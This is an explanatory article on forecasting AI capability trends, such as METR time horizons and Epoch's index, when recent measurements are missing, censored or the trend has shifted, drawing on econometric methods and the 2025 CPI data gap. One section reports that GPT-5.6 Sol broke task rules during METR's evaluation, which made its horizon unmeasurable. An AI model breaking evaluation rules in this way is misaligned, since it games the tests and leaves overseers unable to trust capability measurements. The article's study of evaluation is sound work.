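# Forecasting AI capability trends when recent data are missing or the trend has shifted

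## What a capability trend is and how it is extended

Forecasts of AI capability use measurements of existing AI systems to estimate how capable later systems will be. Most do this by extrapolation. A forecaster plots the scores of past models against their release dates, fits a line through the points and reads off the line's value at a future date. The results have practical uses because many AI developers have committed to letting measured capabilities determine which safeguards they put in place, as Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

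Extrapolation needs a recent measurement to start from and a past rate of progress that still applies. But the newest measurements may be missing or unusable, or the pace may have changed. Economic forecasters have dealt with both problems for decades, because official figures arrive months late and recessions change trends. AI forecasters can borrow many of their methods.

### Time horizons

The best-known capability trend is the growth in AI models' time horizons, tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

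To obtain it, METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks against the clock. Some tasks take seconds (picking the shell script out of four file names takes three), writing a certain data-conversion script takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a piece of trading software takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times or, where METR has no reliable times, an estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time:

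p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit estimates h and β separately for each model. When a task is as long as h, the bracket is zero and the success probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to h / (h + t), so a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 75% of its attempts at four-hour tasks and 25% at 36-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

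A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper and still succeeded at several tasks of over four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the curve-fitting correctly, but a summary line wrongly describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. A model that succeeds half the time at a given task length may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

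The tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, well specified and can be scored automatically. How much this matters is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses company data to estimate the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Its estimates are about nine minutes inside Google and an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI, whereas benchmark trends imply hours. The comparison is rough because an expert inside a company works much faster than METR's contractors do on unfamiliar code, up to ten times faster by the essay's own estimate. It is still a good reason to treat a forecast of the time horizon as a forecast of performance only on tasks like METR's.

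### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the frontier series

A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score, is informative only for a while. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, and models now move from the low scores to the high ones quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which "combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale" (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

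The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each model has one number for its capability, like a chess rating, and that each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise with capability. A model's expected score follows an S-curve as its capability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The fit finds the values that best reproduce the known scores, which in the 2025 version cover about 200 models and about 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

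Only the gap between capability and difficulty affects a score, so the scale has no natural zero and it would be meaningless to say that the ECI had "doubled". Forecasters instead extend it in points per year. The index also shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and one number cannot show that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at everything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI, that also covers models it has not released.

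With either measure, forecasters mostly care about the best model available, not the average one, so they work with a *frontier series*, the best score that any model has reached up to each date. In METR's January 2026 estimates, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. Claude Opus 4 was released a month later but has a horizon of only 101 minutes, so it doesn't change the series, while GPT-5 raises it to 214 minutes. A frontier series never falls, and it rises in steps, one for each record. It also has few data points. Of the 14 models METR re-estimated that January, it counted 11 as state of the art. If the evaluator skips a record-setting model, the series stays flat even though the true frontier rose.

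### The line and its parts

METR's frontier series looks roughly straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic, and so the usual forecasting equation is

log₂ h(t) = a + t/d

where h(t) is the time horizon at date t, a is the starting level and d is the *doubling time*, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. Each time t advances by d, the right-hand side grows by one, and a step of one in a base-2 logarithm is a doubling. Kwa and colleagues estimated d by ordinary least squares, regressing the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date, and found 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

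An exponential fits METR's data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which climbs to infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, which eventually levels off, is harder to reject because its early part looks exponential. METR's objection to fitting one is that without any sign of a slowdown, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both arguments rest on past data, so they don't rule out a change in the trend next year.

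The logarithmic axis also treats every tenfold increase in human time as an equal step, which may be wrong for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without this assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's January estimates put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes. The frontier crossed the easy stretch between those estimates, so some of the measured growth in those years may be due to the choice of scale.

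The doubling time is more certain than the level. Tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for AI, and a suite with easier tasks raises every model's horizon, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler, tested the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But this result applies only to re-timing the same tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and moved to new evaluation software, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed.

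The *estimation window* is the stretch of past data that a forecaster uses to fit the line. A long window gives more points and a steadier estimate, but it may include years unlike the present. A *trend shift* is a lasting change in the level or slope of the trend, which econometricians call a structural break. A single unusually good model can look like a trend shift for months without being one. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. It has to be wider than the confidence interval for the doubling time because the future value also depends on errors in the starting point, the scatter of individual models around the line, and whether the trend holds.

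### A projection to December 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026, has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in a March 2026 analysis by METR. Suppose that a forecaster has this value and nothing later, and wants the frontier on December 4, 2026, which is 302 days on. The calculation is

h = 12 hours × 2^(302/d)

and everything depends on d. METR's January fits offer three values, one for each estimation window. The window that starts in 2019 joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the newer ones. The last column of the table applies the same doubling times to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work, which Kwa and colleagues chose as a milestone.

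| Data used in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in 302 days | Projected horizon, December 4, 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.54 | about 35 hours | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.31 | about 59 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 3.41 | about 127 hours | January 2027 |

These values are projections, and all of them lie above 16 hours, the point past which METR calls values from its January suite unreliable. METR published a further assessment on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's enlarged suite includes far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The projections start in February to show what happens when a forecaster lacks such an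 update.

The three doubling times also predate March 3, 2026, when METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by flattening the fitted success curves. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The starting value of 12 hours includes the correction but the doubling times do not, so the doubling times are probably a little too short. The January figures rise from about five minutes for GPT-4o (2024) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), a span of six doublings. Lowering the Opus 4.5 figure by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. By this rough estimate, the 88.6-day doubling time would lengthen by about 5% and the 127 hours would fall to roughly 112, but the three answers would still differ.

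### No recent value, and no agreed rate

One of the two problems in this example is the age and quality of the starting value. Opus 4.6's 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width of that interval to a nearly exhausted set of tasks. Extending both ends at the 130.8-day doubling time gives a December range of about 26 to 327 hours. Only a better measurement of the starting value would narrow that range, even if the right doubling time were known.

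The other problem is estimating the growth rate, which would remain even with a perfect starting value. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she suspected that recent progress was faster and raised her median to 24. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to that figure, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative. A forecaster can accept that progress has been faster lately without assuming that the faster rate will continue. The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

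For the data since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. From the same 12-hour start, that gives a December horizon of 44 to 85 hours, a range that excludes both of the other projections, 35 and 127 hours. The interval covers uncertainty about the slope within one window, but not about whether that window is the right one. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar limit in their forecast for one-month tasks. They say most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, and their calculated range leaves both out.

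An old starting value and disagreement about the rate make each other worse. With a reliable measurement from 30 days before the target date, the fastest and slowest of the three rates would give forecasts only 14% apart. From a starting point 302 days before, the forecasts differ by a factor of 3.7, and the disagreement about the rate becomes the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

The missing points are also the ones that could settle the disagreement. Suppose the doubling time dropped from 196.5 days to 88.6 at some date. Ninety days later, the frontier would be about 1.5 times higher than the old line predicts, which is well inside the error of a single measurement like that of Opus 4.6. The forecaster would need several more models, or several more months, to distinguish the change from measurement error. In simulations of their benchmark method, Ho and colleagues could reliably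 detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but this test needs the scores from those months. If the last usable measurement came before the shift, the old line fits every available point and the forecaster has no warning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a November 2026 commentary on Anthropic, describes a real case in which one could still argue from the released models alone for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, and that argument failed only once the series included models the company had kept internal.

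## Why the newest measurements are missing

The harm from missing data depends on why they are missing. Some gaps only make the fitted trend less certain, but others make it too steep or too flat, and the remaining points don't show the error.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability of a gap depends on, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Here, y is the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which may be missing, and x is what the forecaster knows about every model, such as its release date and developer.

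- *Missing completely at random*: P(missing | x, y) is the same for every model. A computer fault that deletes results regardless of the model has this effect.
- *Missing at random*: P(missing | x, y) = P(missing | x). If an evaluator closes every August, the August releases are missing, but a strong August release is no likelier to be missing than a weak one.
- *Missing not at random*: the probability depends on y even among models with the same x. This happens when a test cannot score the strongest models.

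Data are "missing at random" when facts the forecaster already has explain which measurements are missing. The name is misleading, because the pattern can be completely systematic, as in the August example.

When a forecaster fits a line to every measured model, gaps that depend only on the release date make the slope less precise but don't bias it, provided the true trend is straight. If the trend bends during the gap, the fit misses the bend. Gaps that depend on the horizon bias the slope, and the forecaster cannot tell from the observed data alone whether this has happened, because checking would require the missing values.

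A frontier series is more sensitive to missing data. Leaving a model out can lower the series but never raise it, so even completely random gaps bias it downward. If the evaluator misses records at a steady rate, the series stays below the true frontier by a roughly constant amount, and its slope is roughly unchanged. If the misses become more frequent, the shortfall grows and the fitted doubling time is too long.

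### Skipped and delayed models

METR warns on its tracker that it has limited capacity and may publish a model's horizon some time after release or skip the model. Even a smooth evaluation takes a week or two. Staff connect the model to software that gives it tools, adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks and run six attempts at each task in the main set. They then rerun attempts that failed for technical reasons and review suspicious results by hand.

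METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the tracker on February 20, 2026, 15 days after its release. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, took longer. METR tested an early version in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and added the model to the tracker on May 8. Mythos Preview was still the newest entry at the start of September, when METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without horizons.

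If a delay depends only on how busy METR is, the value is missing at random, and the main effect is that the forecast starts from an older measurement. But two of METR's practices connect the gaps to capability. First, METR tends to prioritise evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. This probably favours strong models, which reduces gaps in the frontier series. Second, it publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable. Since METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, the models that would raise the frontier most are less likely to get a published value. Their values are therefore missing not at random, which makes the estimated trend too slow.

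### Unreleased models

The tracker covers only public models, so when a developer holds a model back because it is so capable, its value is again missing not at random. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models stronger than any public one when METR examined the company in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the rise in the company's estimated speed-up, from 1.7 to 1.9 times, to the inclusion of unreleased models. Governments can also block a model. The Decoder's coverage of METR's summer results noted that the US government was blocking Mythos 5, which was probably stronger than Mythos Preview.

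These models count as missing if the forecast is about what AI companies will be able to do, but a forecaster can leave them out if it is about what the public will be able to use next year. When forecasting what companies can do, a steady delay between building and releasing models causes only limited error. With a three-month delay and a doubling time of 131 days, the public frontier is at about 62% of the internal one and grows at the same rate. The estimated growth rate becomes wrong when the delay changes, for instance because developers become more cautious as their models improve.

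### Runs that break the rules

Sometimes an evaluator runs all the tests and still has no usable number. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model broke the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the attempts in which it broke the rules.

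| Rule-breaking attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or around 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The model falls just short of Opus 4.6 when counted the usual way, which leaves the frontier series unchanged, but it would set a record under either of the other two treatments.

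Each treatment rests on an assumption about whether the model would have solved the task within the rules, which nobody observed. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it never would have, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well as in its remaining attempts, but for several of the long tasks no attempts remained. The answer therefore lies somewhere between the lowest and highest figures. METR's usual practice biases the horizon downwards if the model could have solved some of those tasks within the rules, and the bias grows if later models break the rules more often.

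METR still needed to judge the model's risks. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for a safety decision. But because the judgement is partly based on the trend, a forecaster who entered it as a data point would be using the trend as evidence for itself.

### Corrected and retired benchmarks

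A value can also go missing because the test behind it changes. METR's original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, has results only for models up to November 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced it with version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. METR did not re-test some old models because they had been far from the frontier when they were released and were therefore unlikely to change the trend. It chose which models to leave out using scores it already had, so their values are missing at random, and leaving them out has little effect on the frontier series.

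A forecaster who keeps using the old version of a test has no recent data points, but would have fewer old ones after switching to the new version. Joining the two sets of results without adjustment makes a change in the test look like a change in AI capabilities.

Corrections can also create false trends. The mistake that METR fixed on March 3, 2026 had inflated recent horizons the most, so anyone who combined figures saved before that date with figures published afterwards would see a false slowdown. Further revisions may have the same effect, because METR found later that month that most reasonable alternatives to its statistical model would lower recent 50% horizons, though they often raise the 80% ones.

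### Models beyond the longest tasks

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long, The Decoder reports. Locating the 50% point on the fitted success curve requires tasks on both sides of it, including a good number that the model often fails. Short tasks that the model nearly always solves add almost no information. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that its measurements would not be precise enough for numerical comparisons or extrapolation.

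The suite reached this limit quickly. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", only weeks after introducing it. The limit applied to every model that METR measured with this suite before its November update.

"At least 16 hours" is a *censored observation*, a measurement that gives only an upper or lower limit on the true value. It is more informative than a blank, but a forecaster who treats it as exactly 16 hours will underestimate the trend. For example, if the frontier doubles every four months but the test cannot measure above eight hours, the recorded results will stay at eight hours while the frontier keeps doubling.

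| Month | True horizon | log₂ of true horizon | Recorded horizon | log₂ of recorded horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 3 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 8 | 16 hours | 4 | 8 hours | 3 |

The least-squares slope is Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the month, y is the logarithm and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. The denominator is 32 for both the true and the recorded values. With the true values, the numerator is 8 and the slope is 1/4, which is one doubling every four months. Using the recorded values reduces the numerator to 4 and the slope to 1/8, so the doubling time becomes eight months. The line fitted to the recorded values predicts a horizon of 12.7 hours for month 12, which is below the 32 hours on the true trend and even below the horizon that the best model already had at month 8.

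Dropping the last point would give the right answer here only because the other two lie exactly on the line. Real models scatter around a trend, so as the trend nears the ceiling, models that are strong for their date exceed the ceiling and drop out of the data, leaving the weaker ones. If the trend is exactly at the ceiling and the scatter has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the remaining models average 0.4 doublings below the trend. This flattens the fitted line again, though less than before.

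### Fitting a trend to censored values

The remedy is to tell the fit only that the last value lies above the limit. Suppose that log horizons follow y = a + b·t + e, where e is normally distributed scatter with standard deviation s. The *likelihood* measures how probable the data are for given values of a, b and s, and the forecaster chooses the line that makes it largest. An exact measurement contributes the probability density at the observed value,

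(1/s) · φ((y − a − b·t) / s)

and a censored one contributes the probability of any value above the limit c,

P(y > c) = Φ((a + b·t − c) / s)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Multiplying the contributions of all the points gives the likelihood. Economists call this the Tobit model, after James Tobin, who introduced it in 1958 for household spending, which cannot fall below zero.

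In the example, a line that predicts 16 hours for month 8 is no longer counted as off by a whole doubling, because 16 hours is above the limit. If s is half a doubling, the likelihood is largest at a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to the true value of four. The estimate is slightly too short because a censored point can only pull the line up. If s is a full doubling, the estimate drops to just under three months. The result therefore depends on s, which the forecaster has to take from other data because three points are too few to measure the scatter.

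The method also assumes that the scatter keeps the same shape and size above the limit, and that the trend stays straight there. We can't check either assumption with the censored values. The method needs a firm limit too, and 16 hours isn't one, since METR's interval for Mythos Preview extends down to 8.5 hours. Most importantly, a censored point can rule out slow progress much better than it can measure fast progress, because once the trend line is well above the limit, making it steeper hardly changes the probability of exceeding the limit. Only the older, exact points then stop the slope from rising further.

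METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview may do little to show how fast horizons are growing. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February, the horizon would reach 14.5, 16 or 18.3 hours by the end of March with doubling times of 196.5, 130.8 or 88.6 days, respectively. METR's interval is wide enough that its estimate is compatible with all three.

Human completion times are also censored. A professional who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish, but METR's average excludes failed attempts, which makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%, although the doubling time barely changes. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, as Fithian notes. The hardest tasks are therefore the most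 likely to lack a proper measurement. ErnestScribbler adds that the public data cannot rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. That would make the long tasks look too short and the recent horizons too low, and it could also change the doubling time.

### An audit of the public evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how far such gaps extend across the public record. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from the relation between capability and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The data did not support this without strong extra assumptions, so Costa audited the data instead. The audit covers evidence published up to August 12, 2026, and includes 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections. Of the systems, 27 are closed and 35 are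 open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model. Costa selected the systems for the planned analysis and for their importance, so the audit's percentages describe this sample, not AI systems in general.

To relate compute to time horizons, a forecaster needs both values for the same system. The sample has compute estimates for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a horizon. That last figure overstates the gap because Costa used only Time Horizon 1.1 results, and METR has also measured open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its update log. Adding them might increase the number of systems with both values, but most of the additions would be behind the frontier.

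Costa considers the missing compute data "unlikely to be ignorable" because disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the model is closed. If so, a forecaster cannot simply fit the complete cases and disregard the rest. In Rubin's terms, this variation shows that the values are not missing completely at random. They could still be missing at random, because a forecaster can observe all three facts and adjust for them. But this doesn't help with the newest models, because adjusting for date and model type requires comparing undisclosed systems with similar disclosed ones, and the sample contains no closed systems released in 2026 whose compute was disclosed.

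Costa then tested whether results from different versions of a benchmark can be put on one scale. For the seven systems that METR measured with both suites, Costa regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one. A slope of one would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. The estimated slope is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. This is consistent with METR's own results, since dividing its old doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR obtained with the new suite.

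The other comparison used six systems tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 1.31 for percentages and 1.98 for their logarithms, but 0.98 on the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Whether the change of test distorts the trend therefore depends partly on which scale the analyst uses. Both samples are also too small for a firm answer. They give an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a slope of 1 only if the difference is about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

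Of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit, 52 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa measures this concentration by adding up the squares of the sources' shares, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the findings are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources, although at least 16 sources contribute. The 52 findings amount to exactly two for each of the 26 systems with horizons, which suggests that they include both the 50% and the 80% horizon of each system. If so, counting each system once would lower METR's share from 73% to 58%. Its measurements would still share the same tasks, human completion times and statistical model. An error in any of these would affect all the measurements, and testing more models in the same way would not reveal it.

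## Filling a gap from the measure's own past

A forecaster without a recent measurement can estimate one from older values of the same measure. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what they assume about growth during the gap. In the formulas below, y(T) is the last observed value, at date T, and ŷ is an estimate. For the ECI, y is the score, and for time horizons it is the logarithm of the horizon.

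### Carrying forward and interpolating

The simplest method is to carry the last value forward:

ŷ(T + k) = y(T)

where k is the time since the last measurement. If the measure actually grows by g per year, the estimate is too low by g · k. Epoch AI puts the growth of the ECI frontier since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so a value carried forward for six months would be about seven points too low.

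For a frontier series, carrying the last value forward is correct unless a better model exists that nobody has measured. A forecaster should therefore check whether any models were released during the gap but not measured.

Interpolation draws a straight line between the values on either side of the gap. If A and B are the dates of those values,

ŷ(t) = y(A) + (y(B) − y(A)) · (t − A) / (B − A)

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between horizons of 4 and 16 hours is 8 hours, not 10. Interpolation needs a measurement from after the gap, so it cannot extend a series to the present, but it can fill gaps in the past data that a forecaster uses to fit a line.

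An interpolated value estimates the trend, and individual models scatter around it. Epoch's September 2026 data list 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. If we delete each of the 11 records between those two in turn and interpolate from its neighbours, the estimates miss by 1.2 points on average, or about a month of progress. Interpolation also adds no new information, so a forecaster who counts an interpolated value as a measurement will get a prediction interval that is too narrow.

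### The missing prices of October 2025

A US federal government shutdown suspended most work on the consumer price index, a measure of inflation, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, could not collect October's prices. It cancelled the October report and moved November's to December 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025). But it still needed October values, because it calculates each month's index from the previous month's.

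The Bureau of Labor Statistics filled in missing October 2025 prices by carrying old values forward. *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau used September prices for goods and services but April rents. It used April rents because it surveys a different group of homes each month and returns to each group after six months. It then takes the sixth root of the group's six-month change to get a monthly change. Copying April's rents into October made the change zero, so the indexes for rent and owners' equivalent rent (an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes) did not change that month.

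This distorted the rent figures for longer than the others. Suppose that all prices rise by 0.3% a month. A shop price collected in November is 0.6% above the September price that the bureau had carried forward, so the index immediately returns to the right level. The rents collected in November come from different homes than October's. They are 1.8% higher than in May, and the bureau takes the sixth root of that change to get a monthly increase of 0.3%. The rent index therefore gains November's increase but not October's, and it stays too low until the bureau surveys the October homes again in April 2026. The increase for that month is then about twice the normal size, because the bureau takes the sixth root of a 12-month change.

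The November figures met with widespread scepticism. Tipswatch's *What's inside the foggy November inflation report?* (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that inflation in several stubborn categories "seemed to nearly evaporate", above all in housing, which makes up about a third of the index. Graham's *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing* concludes that for several months the frozen rents probably made housing inflation look lower than it was.

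Economists at the bureau later recalculated the rent index using other methods, so this is a rare case in which several ways of filling the same gap can be compared.

| Treatment of October's rents | Change in October | 12-month inflation, November | Change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward (official figures) | 0% | 2.96% | 0.49% |
| Given November's monthly change | 0.24% | 3.21% | 0.26% |
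| Given the average of September's and November's changes | 0.26% | 3.23% | 0.23% |
| Given the average change for the same group of homes since April 2021 | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0.05% |

In each row, the changes for October and April add up to about 0.49%, because the April survey set the total. If the rents of these homes rose evenly over the year, October's true change was about 0.24%. In that case, carrying forward gave too low a figure, and the average since 2021 gave too high a figure because it included years of much faster rent increases. The two methods that used neighbouring months came closest. Nobody observed October's rents, so an uneven rise could change this ranking.

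The Bureau of Labor Statistics knew that carrying old prices forward underestimates inflation when prices are rising. It normally fills a missing price from the price changes of similar items in the same month, and carries the old price forward only when it has no such items. In October it had none. It kept to this documented procedure because a new method chosen at the last minute might have looked like manipulation, and because testing and approving one would have delayed the figures. For seasonal adjustment, which could wait for November's data, the bureau instead interpolated October's index as the geometric mean of the September and November indexes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland filled October's inflation rate with its forecasting model, as its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes.

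AI forecasters face the same kind of distortion when an evaluator skips two record-setting models and then measures a third. Someone who fits a trend to the carried-forward values might see a slowdown and then an acceleration, even if progress was steady.

### Average levels and average growth

For some series, the average of past levels is a good estimate of a missing value. These series return to a mean, which we can write as

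ŷ(T + k) = μ + φ^k · (y(T) − μ)

where μ is the long-run average and φ, between zero and one, is the share of a deviation that survives each period. If inflation averages 2%, now stands at 5% and has a φ of 0.5 per year, the estimate is 3.5% after one year and 2.75% after two. A season's rainfall has a φ close to zero in many places, because a wet winter does little to make the next one wet. The average of many past winters is then a better guess than last winter's total.

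A rising series has no fixed level to return to, so its past average is below its current level. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI score of 126.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, has a score of 161.7. Their average is about 144, which the frontier had already passed in March 2025. Using more history makes the average more out of date, because if growth is steady, the average over the past n years equals the level n/2 years ago.

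The quantity that might be stable in such a series is its growth:

ŷ(T + k) = y(T) + ḡ · k, where ḡ = (y(T) − y(0)) / T

The series starts at date 0, and ḡ is its average growth. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier gained 35.5 points in 1,136 days, or 11.4 points a year. Only the first and last values affect ḡ, because the gains between them add up to the same total whatever path the series took. The estimate is therefore easy to calculate, but it is sensitive to errors in those two values and doesn't show whether growth sped up or slowed down between them.

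### Shrinking recent growth towards the long-run rate

If growth has recently been faster than its long-run average, the forecaster must decide how much of the difference will last. One formula covers the whole range of answers:

g = g_L + ρ · (g_R − g_L)

where g_L is the long-run rate, g_R is the recent rate and ρ is the share of the difference that the forecaster expects to continue. Setting ρ to one extrapolates recent growth in full, and setting it to zero ignores it.

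Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, estimated ρ for national economies by comparing growth in income per person from one decade to the next, using data for up to 142 countries since 1950. ρ was between 0.2 and 0.4 for consecutive decades, and mostly lower for decades further apart. Past growth explained only 6% to 13% of the variation in the next decade's growth.

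When Pritchett and Summers wrote, China's income per person was growing about 9% a year. Their simplest regression for 2000–2010 has a constant of 2.3% and a coefficient of 0.205, so it would predict 2.3% + 0.205 · 9%, or 4.1% a year. Over a decade, that raises income by about half, while 9% growth would more than double it. The only fact about China in the equation is its growth rate. Pritchett and Summers argued that forecasters who extrapolate exceptional growth treat a temporary condition as a permanent trait of the country, but they did not claim that a sharp slowdown was inevitable.

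The argument partly applies to AI. Someone who selects a period because progress was fast will tend to choose one in which temporary causes helped, such as a new training method with easy early gains. But the value of 0.3 can't be reused for AI, because Pritchett and Summers estimated it from many countries over several decades, whereas AI has one frontier and very few distinct periods of growth.

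Shrinking also fails if the trend has shifted permanently. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier grew by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. With 8.3 as the long-run rate and a ρ of 0.3, the forecast is 10.5 points a year. If the faster pace is permanent, this forecast falls behind by another five points every year. The average growth since GPT-4 also underestimates the new rate, though by less as new data come in. It was 9.3 points a year when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and 11.4 by April 2026, still well below 15.5.

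A *damped trend* makes the recent rate fade gradually instead of cutting it at once. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced this method in 1985. In its simplest form,

ŷ(T + k) = y(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^k) · b

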